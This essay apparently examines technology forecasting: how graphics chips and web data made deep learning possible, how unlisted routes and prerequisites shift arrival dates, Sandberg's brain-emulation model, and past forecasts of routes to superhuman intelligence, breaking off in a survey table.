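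Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) discussed several ways to get more out of CPUs in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, but none helped enough. Special instructions could speed up the arithmetic by a factor of four at most. The 60,000 images in a standard set of handwritten digits did not fit in the CPU's fast memory, so the processor had to keep fetching data from slower memory. Spreading the work over many computers was hard because of delays in sending messages between them, which matter a great deal when a program changes the weights after every few images and each change depends on the previous ones.

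Graphics chips had their own bottleneck in getting data onto the card. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5 percent of that time spent on the multiplication itself. They got around this by keeping the weights on the card throughout training and sending the training examples in large batches.

### Chips made for neural networks

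The main algorithms are much older than the hardware that made them useful. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963 and says other researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small pattern everywhere in an image, date from 1982, and researchers first trained one with backpropagation in 1989.

People also knew that neural networks needed parallel hardware, and many companies tried to supply it. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer engineers, lists neural network chips and machines from Intel, Siemens, Philips, IBM, Texas Instruments and others in the late 1980s and 1990s. Intel's ETANN chip, announced in 1989, had 64 artificial neurons and 10,240 connections. The Computer History Museum quotes John Dvorak, a columnist at the time: "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing."

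Some of these products found customers. *Artificial neural networks in hardware* (Misra and Saha, 2010) reports that physicists used one to filter data from particle collisions. But it also mentions a test of two commercial machines on a small problem, in which most training runs were either slower than on an ordinary workstation or only moderately faster.

Even well-designed specialized chips were at an economic disadvantage. Rückert and Merényi (2012), in *Parallel Neural Hardware*, recall that small design teams could only use manufacturing technology that was a generation or two old, while large chip companies had the newest technology and could charge mass-production prices. A specialized chip might start with an advantage and lose it within a few years. The designers also made some mistakes. Anguita and Valle (2001), in *Perspectives on dedicated hardware implementations*, complain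 that hardware researchers simplified the algorithms to fit their chips and usually did not test the results thoroughly on real applications.

### From games to handwriting

Gamers bought graphics cards in huge numbers, which made powerful chips affordable for machine learning. In 2005, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard wrote in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster" and proposed using graphics cards instead. A high-end card cost $200 to $500, and faster cards that could run the same programs would soon follow. Steinkraus and Simard worked at Microsoft, where training a handwriting recognizer could take three weeks or more.

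At that time a graphics card could only draw, so the researchers had to write their calculation as a series of drawing operations. The program stored numbers as the colors of pixels and did arithmetic by coloring in triangles. In their best usable result, the card trained a network 3.3 times as fast as a basic program on a CPU. But Intel's mathematics library made the same CPU 2.2 times faster, which reduced the card's advantage to a factor of 1.5. For a small network, the card was slower than the CPU running that library. A card from another manufacturer reached a factor of 7, but it rounded numbers so coarsely that the trained network made about twice as many errors.

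Software and graphics cards both improved over the next few years. In 2006, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, by Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, showed how to turn each layer of a convolutional network into a multiplication of two tables of numbers, which graphics chips do well. In 2007 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its graphics chips in a language similar to C, without having to express their calculations as drawing operations. Ian Buck, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, had moved to Nvidia and led the work on CUDA. This spillover was partly deliberate, because Nvidia wanted customers outside gaming, although it had scientific computing in general in mind more than neural networks.

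In 2009, Raina and colleagues found that a graphics card was 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU running well-optimized code, with the largest networks gaining the most. They estimated that a network with 100 million weights would take about a day to train instead of several weeks. Comparable published networks had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

A year later Cireşan and colleagues trained networks on a graphics card, about 40 times faster than on a CPU, and set a record on the handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.35 percent. The previous record of 0.39 percent had required a more complicated method. They used plain backpropagation with more layers, more units and many slightly distorted copies of the training images.

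### ImageNet and the web

Most researchers changed their minds because of a result in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to recognize 1,000 kinds of object in photographs. The winning entry by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), left the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They trained a network with 60 million weights in five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, which Nvidia sold to gamers.

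The training set of about 1.2 million labeled photographs mattered as much as the cards. ImageNet's creators collected the pictures from the web and paid people online to label them. The labeling was planned, but the photographs were a spillover, since people had posted them to share with friends or to illustrate web pages. In 1989, when convolutional networks and backpropagation were first combined, there was no web to collect pictures from.

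Text followed the same pattern. In 2020, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 almost entirely on text that people had written for human readers. Sixty percent of the training mix came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and some of the rest came from Wikipedia.

### What researchers expected before 2012

Several researchers were right about the chips years in advance. Steinkraus and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that graphics chips were improving faster than CPUs, and correctly predicted that their speed advantage would grow with each generation. Raina and colleagues wrote in 2009 that graphics chips could "revolutionize" deep learning, but they had in mind unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled examples, whereas the 2012 winner learned from labeled ones.

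Someone who judged by accuracy in spring 2009 would have had reason to prefer other methods to convolutional neural networks running on these chips. That April, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* described a small project by Alex Krizhevsky, who later led the ImageNet entry. The central operation ran 125 to 150 times faster on a graphics card than on a CPU. But the network classified only 58 percent of images correctly among ten classes, while Krizhevsky's best result with other methods was about 65 percent.

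In 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues cut the error rate on those ten classes to 19.5 percent (*Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*). In February 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reported that their networks made half as many errors as people did on a test of recognizing traffic signs (*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*). The ImageNet result was therefore less sudden than it seemed to people who had not been following this work.

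Even some specialists in neural hardware did not foresee the role of graphics chips. In April 2012, a few months before the contest, Rückert and Merényi called them an interesting platform for large neural networks, alongside reconfigurable chips, processors with many cores and custom designs. They saw "no clear consensus" on how to build massively parallel networks, and thought that an artificial brain would remain "for a very long time, if not forever, a fantasy". Forecasters who extrapolated the price of computing did not have to predict which kind of hardware would provide the computing.

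### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning is the main example. Most of the algorithms existed by 1989, but common processors ran them poorly. Hooker calls the long wait for recognition "the lost decades", which ended when chips designed for video games turned out to run the algorithms well.

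This argument makes one claim about timing and another about which idea wins, and the evidence for the second is fairly good. Steinkraus and colleagues considered several rival methods for their graphics card, including decision trees and support vector machines, but rejected them because they needed to access memory too often. Support vector machines were among the leading methods for recognizing digits at the time. Raina and colleagues observed that some of these rivals, such as linear support vector machines, were easy to run on multicore CPUs, while the neural networks they studied were not. Without graphics chips, the trend toward CPUs with more cores might well have favored the rival methods.

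Better hardware choices probably could not have saved whole decades. In 2010, the best network of Cireşan and colleagues took 115 hours to train on a graphics chip. An ordinary processor of the time, running at a fortieth of the speed, would have needed about six months. They say that processors were at least 20 times slower still when researchers first tried such networks on the same digits in the 1990s, so the same run would then have taken about ten years. A better parallel chip would have helped, but companies did try to build such chips, including some designed for neural networks. Researchers would also have needed a million labeled photographs, which a better chip could not provide.

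### How long the delay might have been

The most natural reply to Hooker is that computing was getting cheaper anyway, so deep learning would have arrived a little later without any help from gamers. Hooker gives no estimate of the delay and concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to model, but a rough calculation is possible. If graphics chips made training s times cheaper, and the computing power that a euro buys grows by a factor of g each decade, then the same training would have become affordable without them after about

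10 × log(s) / log(g) years.

Cireşan and colleagues measured a speed-up of 40 and put g at between 100 and 1,000. If we treat the speed-up as a cost saving, which is reasonable for cards that sold for a few hundred dollars, the delay is 5 to 8 years. Hooker says that microprocessor performance rose by about three orders of magnitude between 1980 and 2010, or a factor of 10 per decade. Using this for g lengthens the delay to 16 years. Rückert and Merényi note that progress in microprocessors had also slowed after 2005.

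The real delay would probably have been shorter than 16 years, though, partly because algorithms were also improving. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that one change to the function f made a test network learn six times faster. By the same formula, that speedup is equivalent to about four years of falling computing prices if g is 100, or eight if g is 10. Rich organizations could also have bought more processors. If each of the two cards in the ImageNet entry matched 40 processors, then 80 processors could in principle also have trained the network in a week. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats in frames from YouTube videos. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reports training a network of similar size on three machines with graphics cards.

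So anyone willing to pay for the hardware and solve the communication problem could have trained a network like the 2012 winner without graphics chips. With graphics chips, a few graduate students could test an unfashionable idea for the price of two gaming cards, without first persuading a company to set aside a data center. Had those chips not existed, a delay of several years seems more likely than no delay or a delay of decades. Such a delay would be a large error for a forecast that names a year, even though it would change the history of AI only modestly.

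### AI now pays for its own chips

AI has since become the main market for these chips. Training the 2012 network took about 260 hours of graphics card time, counting both cards. Yazdanbakhsh (2025) reports in *Beyond Moore's Law* that Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023, took 1.72 million hours on much faster chips. Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, adds that chip companies now prioritize AI in their plans, even at the expense of traditional scientific computing.

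Nvidia's main business has shifted from gaming to data centers. In 2005 its revenue was about $2 billion, mostly from graphics chips. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, its revenue was about $216 billion, including about $194 billion from data centers and about $16 billion from gaming.

This makes the supply of computing for AI much easier to forecast than it was in 2005. A forecaster then would have had to predict how much gamers would spend, guess that Nvidia would make its chips easy to program, and realize that neural networks would benefit more than competing methods. Now a forecaster can start from companies' AI spending plans, many of which are public, and estimate how much computing each dollar will buy. In February 2026 Amazon said it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave a range of $175 billion to $185 billion, with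 much of the money in both cases going to data centers for AI. The chips are also partly predictable, since Hooker reports that a new generation takes two to three years to develop.

Such a projection can still fail if investors lose patience or if factories and power stations fall behind schedule. It is also little help in predicting the progress of methods that need a different kind of chip. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an alternative design for recognizing images, which runs reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on the chips that companies have optimized for today's networks. If the next important idea in AI also runs poorly on those chips, a forecaster who counts them could predict the amount of computing correctly and still miss the idea.

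## How unlisted routes and prerequisites move an arrival date

Deep learning had its main algorithms long before it had the chips and labeled photographs to make them useful. A route is ready only when its last prerequisite arrives, and a capability arrives by whichever route is ready first. If X_p is the date when prerequisite p arrives, the capability arrives at

T = min over routes r of (max over prerequisites p of r of X_p).

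Suppose a capability has two known routes. Route A needs three things, which will arrive in 2031, 2036 and 2050. Route B needs two, which will arrive in 2040 and 2044. Route A will be ready in 2050 and route B in 2044, so the capability will arrive in 2044.

Now suppose a forecaster has all five dates right but has left out a route or a prerequisite. If a third route will be ready in 2038, the capability comes six years earlier than the forecast. If route B also needs a part that will not arrive until 2047, the capability comes three years later. An unlisted route can only make the true date earlier than the forecast, and an unlisted prerequisite can only make it later. Many omissions change nothing. An extra prerequisite for route A would not matter here, because route B would still be ready first. A second route also limits the delay that a missing part can cause. Even if route B's extra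 part never arrived, route A would deliver the capability in 2050.

These rules apply to forecasters who estimate a date from a list of required parts. Someone who asks how long similar inventions took has already made some allowance for forgotten parts, because those inventions had them too. A list can also include parts that turn out to be unnecessary. The chemists who described something like PCR in 1971 expected to add fresh enzyme for every round of copying, but the hot-spring polymerase removed that requirement.

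### Waiting times

Forecasters don't know the dates, so they need probabilities. The simplest assumption is that waiting times are exponential, which means that a technology that has not arrived yet has the same chance of arriving each year, however long people have already waited. If the average wait is m years, the chance that the technology has not arrived after t years is

e^(−t/m).

This is crude, since research usually makes some visible progress before it succeeds, but it makes the arithmetic easy.

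When several independent routes have exponential waiting times, their rates add up. Three routes that each take 60 years on average have a combined rate of 3/60 per year, so the first arrives after 20 years on average. If the forecaster missed a fourth route that takes 30 years on average, the true combined rate is 3/60 + 2/60 = 5/60, and the true average wait is 12 years. The missed route supplies two fifths of that rate, so it arrives first 40 percent of the time.

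The effect depends on how uncertain each route is. If all three known routes took exactly 60 years, the first success would also take 60 years. The average wait for the first success drops to 20 years only because each route has some chance of succeeding unusually early.

A route is open only when all its prerequisites have arrived. If it has three independent prerequisites with an average wait of 10 years each, the first arrives after 10/3 years on average, the next takes another 10/2, and the last another 10, for a total of 18.3 years. With five such prerequisites the average is 22.8 years, so a forecaster who listed only three of the five would be off by four and a half years. Missing one slow prerequisite causes a much larger error, since adding one with an average wait of 40 years to the original three raises the total from 18.3 years to 44.6.

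The same arithmetic shows when a spillover matters. If a route has two prerequisites with average waits of a and b, it takes

a + b − ab/(a + b)

years on average. With waits of 10 and 40 years, that is 42 years. If work in another industry cuts the slow one to 10 years, the route takes 15. If it cuts the fast one from 10 years to 5, the route still takes 40.6.

The slow prerequisite in this example arrives last 80 percent of the time, so an impressive advance in the other usually doesn't change the arrival date. In the early 1960s, for instance, a better laser would have done little for long-distance telephony, because glass fiber still absorbed too much light.

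### Why good estimates can add up to a bad date

Project managers have known about a related problem since the 1950s. In 1959, planners working on the US Navy's Polaris missile published a scheduling method called PERT, whose history Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, reviews. The planner gives an optimistic duration O, a most likely duration L and a pessimistic duration P for each task, and takes the average as

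(O + 4L + P)/6.

The planner then finds the chain of tasks with the longest total and uses that total as the expected length of the project.

Estimates go wrong where several chains of tasks meet, because the next task has to wait for the slowest chain. Ballesteros-Pérez explains this with dice. If a task takes as many months as the roll of a die, it takes 3.5 months on average. If two such tasks run side by side and both have to finish, the average is about 4.5 months, and with ten it is 5.8. PERT would give 3.5 in every case. Its inventors knew that their estimates were "always too small", but a correct calculation was difficult. According to *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network*, the error is large when a project has many parallel chains with similar averages and large variances. A manager may then think that the chance of finishing on time is very good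 when it is very poor.

Research on a new technology often has about the same chance of succeeding each year, however long it has already taken. If a technology depends on three results of this kind, pursued independently and at the same time, and each takes 10 years on average, the expected wait for all three is 18.3 years. A forecaster who used the longest average would say 10 years. That date would be more than eight years too early, even though the list of prerequisites was complete and every estimate was correct. A forecast that is too early is therefore not proof that somebody forgot a prerequisite.

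### Hard to name but easy to date

Having many routes to a capability makes it harder to predict which technology will come first but can make the date easier to predict. Suppose there are ten known, independent routes, each with an average wait of 60 years. Nobody can predict which will come first with more than 10 percent confidence. But the first arrives after 6 years on average, and there is an 80 percent chance that it arrives between about 7 months and 14 years from now. If there were only one route, everyone would know which technology to expect, but the 80 percent range would run from 6 years to 138.

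The forecast with ten routes is also less sensitive to omissions. An unlisted eleventh route of the same kind would reduce the average wait from 6 years to 5.5. If the forecaster knew of only one route, an unlisted second route would reduce the average wait from 60 years to 30.

Uncertainty about the arrival date shrinks in years but not relative to the average wait, because the standard deviation of an exponential waiting time always equals its average. The forecaster also has to know the routes and roughly how fast each is advancing. When the forecaster does, failing to name the first technology is weak evidence that its date was unpredictable.

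Shared prerequisites weaken this result. Suppose each of the ten routes still needs its own 60 years of work on average, but all of them also need the same new material, which takes 40 years on average. The capability now takes an average of about 41 years instead of 6, and the standard deviation rises from 6 years to 39. Having ten routes hardly helps, because none can be completed without the material. On average, four of the ten would lack only the material by the time it arrived, and would then become ready together.

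Steel was a shared prerequisite of this kind in the 19th century. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, explains that furnaces could smelt iron ore at about 1,100°C, but large-scale steelmaking required more than 1,540°C. A 50°C increase was therefore worth little at 1,300°C but an enormous amount at 1,500°C. Henry Bessemer reached the higher temperature in the 1850s by blowing air through molten iron. Cheap steel then made possible skyscrapers, large suspension bridges, barbed wire and eventually mass-produced cars. Someone in 1850 could have studied each of these separately without noticing that their dates all depended on furnace temperature.

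If a common cause makes a route's prerequisites arrive early or late together, a forecast that treats them as independent will, on average, put the route's arrival too late. Treating alternative routes as independent when they share a common cause will, on average, put the first arrival too early. For example, if four independent routes each have a 12.5 percent chance of being ready by a given year, the chance that at least one is ready is 1 − 0.875⁴, or 41 percent. If all four need exactly the same prerequisites, that chance is only 12.5 percent.

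### What people leave off the list

Some barriers are invisible until researchers get close to them. Ayres's main example is nuclear fusion. The hydrogen bomb followed so soon after the fission bomb that most scientists at first assumed a fusion reactor would not be much harder to build than a fission one. Further research revealed unknown instabilities in very hot gas, and solving them became a new prerequisite. Aircraft designers had a similar surprise near the speed of sound, where the power an airplane needs rises sharply.

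Ayres thinks people more often know about a barrier but misjudge how far away the solution is. Charles Babbage, a mathematician without practical engineering experience, badly underestimated the cost and time needed to build his mechanical calculator out of metal parts. Often the solution depends on an advance in another trade. Seventeenth-century scientists knew that accurate navigation required a clock that kept time on a rolling ship. According to Ayres, the solution was a spring-driven clock, but good spring steel was hard to make until Benjamin Huntsman developed a new process in the 1740s. Richard Trevithick's locomotive was too heavy for the wooden and brittle cast-iron rails of its day, and practical railroads depended on rolled iron rails, which came in 1821.

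Occasionally a problem is easier than experts think, sometimes because a solution already exists in another field. In the model, a listed prerequisite that the forecaster expected to take a long time then arrives early through a spillover.

Ayres is more optimistic about forecasting than these examples suggest. He thinks most important inventions were foreseeable to people who knew the technology, and that most were foreseen. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, which suggests that both had seen the same opportunity. Ayres gives X-rays, penicillin, nylon, DDT, lasers and genetic engineering as exceptions that nobody had been looking for. But he accepts that the exact timing of breakthroughs is very difficult to predict and that they often surprise people outside the field, which greatly weakens his case for forecasters whose bottleneck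 lies in someone else's field.

Ayres's 1987 report shows how hard it is to judge how far off an advance is. He observed that progress in computer chess had slowed and that nobody was still predicting when computers would catch up with the best players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion ten years later.

### A date for brain emulation

Forecasters have turned this kind of reasoning into formal methods. Meyer (1988) described a computer program that takes the probability of each component over time and allows for alternative ways to build the system. It then calculates the overall probability and how sensitive that is to each component. Influence diagrams, which show how uncertain factors affect one another, can also map several routes to a technology. But the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) cautions that the diagrams' accuracy depends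 on the quality of the values entered into them.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) applies the "last prerequisite" rule to whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular scanned brain. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each in the following steps.

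- Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs, centered on the detailed electrical behavior of neurons. This determines how much computing power it takes.
- Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
- Draw a future for the price of computing. The model picks data points at random from the historical record and fits an S-shaped curve to them, so that progress eventually levels off. The hardware is ready when the budget buys enough computing power.
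- Draw a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning whole brains begins. Scanning then takes about 10 more years, with a standard deviation of 10.
- Draw the time that neuroscientists need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This starts in the same year as the scanning work but has a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. The model takes the latest of the three dates in every scenario, so it avoids the mistake in PERT. The shared starting year also makes the scanning and neuroscience dates partly dependent on each other, as they probably would be in reality.

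In the main version, the median arrival date is 2064. The chance of arrival is 2.4 percent before 2040, 25 percent before 2053 and 75 percent before 2080. Hardware is the last prerequisite to arrive in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

These dates apply only if emulation arrives. In 20 percent of scenarios, computing levels off before it is powerful enough. With those scenarios included, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40 percent, and it reaches 60 percent only by 2080. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a roughly 50 percent chance by 2064 but omits the condition, and it credits the figure to a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Sandberg also warns against treating the 20 percent as an estimate of whether emulation is possible, since the model assumes that the scientific problems have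 solutions.

Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older set of computing data, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and with a simple exponential curve that never levels off.

| Computing forecast | 25% chance before | Median | 75% chance before | Scenarios that never have enough computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-shaped curve, Nordhaus data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
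| Exponential curve | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The Nordhaus data give a slightly earlier median date for emulation, but a lower probability of reaching it. Most of the scenarios never reach emulation, so the chance of it by 2059 is only about 25 percent. The median looks early because it leaves out the scenarios in which computing falls short.

The exponential curve produces later dates because it follows the long-run trend and gives less weight to the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg writes that the alternatives do not change the conclusions drastically. That is fair for the broad conclusion that emulation could go from very unlikely to quite likely within a few decades, but it is hard to accept for the date. Changing only the curve for the best-measured of the three prerequisites moves the median by 51 years, and the middle halves of the two distributions do not overlap.

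Neuroscience is even harder to estimate. A forecaster would normally look at how long similar projects took, but nobody knows which projects are similar until they understand the problem better. As Sandberg puts it, "the reference class will become apparent too late to be useful". He says the inputs are his own guesses and readers should be very skeptical of the predictions.

The model may be more useful for showing how the last prerequisite to arrive affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will probably emulate small animals first, and people will have time to prepare. If neuroscience comes last, emulation could arrive suddenly after years of little apparent progress. By then, computing might be so cheap that people could run a great many emulations at once.

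### Prerequisites that the model left out

Sandberg's list already looks incomplete. The model counts only processing power, on the grounds that computers will probably have enough storage many years earlier. But a computer also has to move data between its memory and its processors. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) identifies data movement and delays as the main constraint now. It says that every two years, peak processing power has grown about threefold, the rate at which chips can read memory 1.6-fold, and the rate at which they can exchange data 1.4-fold. Over a decade, those rates compound to factors of about 240, 10 and 5. A forecast based only on processing power could therefore predict sufficient hardware much too early.

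The model also does not account for energy, as Sandberg himself points out. Most of the scenarios require far more power than a biological brain uses, and some require more than the world's electricity production at the time.

More recent lists also divide the work differently. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* names three core capabilities: recording brain activity, reconstructing the brain's wiring, and using those data to model brains digitally. In Sandberg's list, scanning covers the brain's structure, while experiments on living brains fall under neuroscience in general. If recording activity is a separate slow step, grouping it with the rest of neuroscience could hide a bottleneck.

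Some changes since 2014 could bring emulation sooner. Sandberg limited the computing budget to a billion dollars, and AI companies now spend far more than that on data centers that an emulation project might rent. Experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect emulation soon, if ever, but some thought that AI could speed it up. AI is a rival route to intelligent software, but its spillovers could also help emulation.

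### Finding the bottleneck

Emulation depends on a network of technologies, many of which have prerequisites of their own. In *Will We Hit a Wall?*, Alstott (2014) argues that most forecasts consider only a fraction of that network. The rest may include a technology that develops slowly and delays everything else. Such bottlenecks can be hard to see, so an accurate forecast needs a detailed description of the network.

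A network of prerequisites can hide a bottleneck. Suppose emulation needs two instruments, one that will take 40 years to develop and another that will take 15. Suppose also that work on the second cannot start until somebody has developed a new material, which takes 15 years, and that the material requires a new manufacturing process, which takes another 15. The second instrument will then be ready after 45 years, even though no step in its chain takes more than 15. A forecaster who looked only at the two instruments would expect the first to be the bottleneck.

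Alstott's more encouraging finding is that forecasters can predict bottlenecks even from noisy forecasts of the individual technologies. This is plausible because finding the slowest technology only requires ranking them correctly. If one technology will take 40 years and the others will take 10, every estimate could be wrong by almost a factor of two in either direction and the 40-year technology would still look slowest. The forecaster would have found the right bottleneck, but the date could still be wrong by nearly 20 years. Alstott points out that knowing the bottleneck is useful to researchers, who can work on the technology that will affect the date.

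*Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020) found that adding information about related technologies improved standard statistical forecasts of patenting by about 20 percent on average. When the forecasts also used the future levels of patenting in those technologies, the improvement reached about 63 percent at its highest. So a good part of the information that would help a forecaster is about the future of other fields, and it is not available in advance. Predicting patenting rates is also much easier than predicting when a technology that does not exist yet will arrive.

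Neither Sandberg's model nor Alstott's network can include a prerequisite that nobody has thought of. Sandberg's model is less vulnerable to unforeseen routes because it doesn't assume how people will achieve each step, so an unexpected scanning method would not necessarily make the forecast wrong. But the model forecasts only when emulation will arrive. If people mainly want intelligent software, another route could produce it first, and the emulation date would be too late as a forecast for intelligent software.

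A forecaster can add an allowance for the unknown, as builders set aside money for surprises. Builders can base theirs on many similar projects. Forecasters of new technologies have much less evidence, although some missiles in Project Hindsight offer a hint, since they still needed many advances after development had started. An allowance widens the range of dates, but it does not show whether to move the median earlier or later, because that depends on whether the forecaster has forgotten a route or a prerequisite.

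## Which technology was expected first and which arrived

Decades ago, several writers listed the routes to greater-than-human intelligence and said which looked most promising, so we can now compare their expectations with what happened. Surveys of AI researchers allow a finer comparison, because respondents estimated when AI would manage dozens of separate tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems.

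### Rival routes to superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, or large computer networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces might connect people to computers so closely that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building AI from scratch, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

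So far AI, the route that looked harder, has advanced much further. Brain implants help some paralyzed people greatly by letting them type or move a cursor, but they have not given anyone superhuman abilities. AI systems now outperform the best people at some intellectual work, including parts of mathematics. Vinge's network route contributed to this through a spillover. Language models learned from text that web users wrote, though the web itself has not become intelligent.

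In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler put molecular manufacturing at the center of the coming changes. He described tiny machines, which he called assemblers, that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. He proposed protein design as the first step. In a 1981 paper he had argued that designing a protein should be easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because a designer can choose sequences that fold predictably. Drexler also expected spillovers in both directions between assemblers and AI. Assemblers would build far better computers and instruments for studying the brain, and automated engineering software would help people design assemblers.

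Drexler was right that protein design would come before accurate prediction of natural proteins' shapes. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, 17 years before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could accurately predict the shapes of most natural proteins. But AI arrived without assemblers. It runs on chips that factories make with increasingly precise versions of older methods, and it is now speeding up protein design. In 2025 Baker's group and its collaborators described AI-designed proteins that protected mice from lethal snake toxins, and by 2026 drug companies were using similar tools to design antibodies. These molecules are valuable, but none is close to a general-purpose assembler.

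### The case for emulation

Brain emulation had a more explicit plan than most of its rivals. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap that divided the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. They estimated that a million dollars would buy enough computing power to simulate a human brain as a network of simplified neurons by about 2019, and in electrical detail by about 2033. They thought human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if electrical detail was enough. Sandberg's later model, with a median date of 2064, built on this work.

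The roadmap argued that emulation was feasible. The economist Robin Hanson went further and argued that it would probably arrive before AI, first in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, and then in *The Age of Em* (2016). He reasoned that people could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. They would need good scanners, good models of individual cells and a very large computer, and progress on each is fairly easy to follow. AI researchers, by contrast, would need an unknown number of insights.

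Hanson supported this with an informal poll asking AI experts how far their own subfield had moved toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked a much larger group a question similar to Hanson's in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer implied that the respondent's own area would reach human level in 19 years. Much of the difference from Hanson's result probably comes from the periods people were describing. Hanson's experts were mostly describing the 20 years before deep learning took off, while the median respondent in 2023 had worked in the area for only five years. Hanson treated the past speed of AI research as a guide to its future speed, but cheap graphics chips and web text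 were about to change that speed.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared five routes to superintelligence: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. He thought the machine routes could produce much greater intelligence than the biological ones, and he doubted that brain implants would lead to superintelligence. He ruled out emulation within about 15 years because several technologies it needed did not exist yet. He could not rule out AI in the same way because someone might have the right insight at any time, though he thought this unlikely in the near future.

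That ranking has held up well, but its categories are very broad. In 2014 "AI" included hand-written logic, simulated evolution and neural networks. Bostrom's example of an early success was somebody programming a self-improving AI on an ordinary personal computer. The systems that arrived learned from a large part of the web and ran in data centers that cost billions of dollars.

### A predicted spillover from brain research

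Bostrom also predicted a spillover that could lead to brain-inspired AI before whole-brain emulation, even if people worked hard on emulation. Before anyone can emulate a whole brain, researchers have to record, map and model pieces of one. That work might reveal how the brain learns or stores memories. Brain-inspired AI needs only those principles and some engineering, so if the engineering is quick, an AI company could build it years before anyone has scanned a complete brain.

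In a 2017 paper, Daniel Eth compared three routes to AGI: AI designed from scratch, AI based loosely on the brain, and brain emulation. Eth argued that the order of the last two depended partly on nanotechnology, because probes small enough to record from huge numbers of neurons inside a living brain would make emulation more likely to come before brain-inspired AI. This forecast is careful about prerequisites because Eth identified a bottleneck and explained how removing it would affect the order.

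AI did get ahead of brain emulation, but partial emulations contributed little to its progress. Neither convolutional networks nor transformers required a detailed map of a brain. Convolutional networks drew partly on experiments on the visual cortex of cats around 1960, long before anyone drew up an emulation roadmap. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from research on machine translation in 2017.

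The clearest spillover now runs from AI to brain emulation. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of the connections between the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. In 2025 another collaboration published a map of a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains about 500 million connections. In both projects, neural networks traced the cells through stacks of microscope images and people corrected the mistakes. A human brain has about a million times the volume of the mouse sample. As of 2026 nobody has emulated even a mouse's brain, but anyone who does will almost certainly have relied on AI.

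### Which tasks researchers expected first

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results of the latest survey in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

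Survey respondents estimate when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent gives three pairs of numbers, each a year and a probability. The organizers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

The table compares some of these years with what happened. The 2016 dates come from the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Most of the 2023 dates come from the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). "By 2033" means respondents gave the task at least an even chance within ten years.

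| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2023 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | By 2033 | Robots fold clothes, but those shown in 2025 were slower than people |
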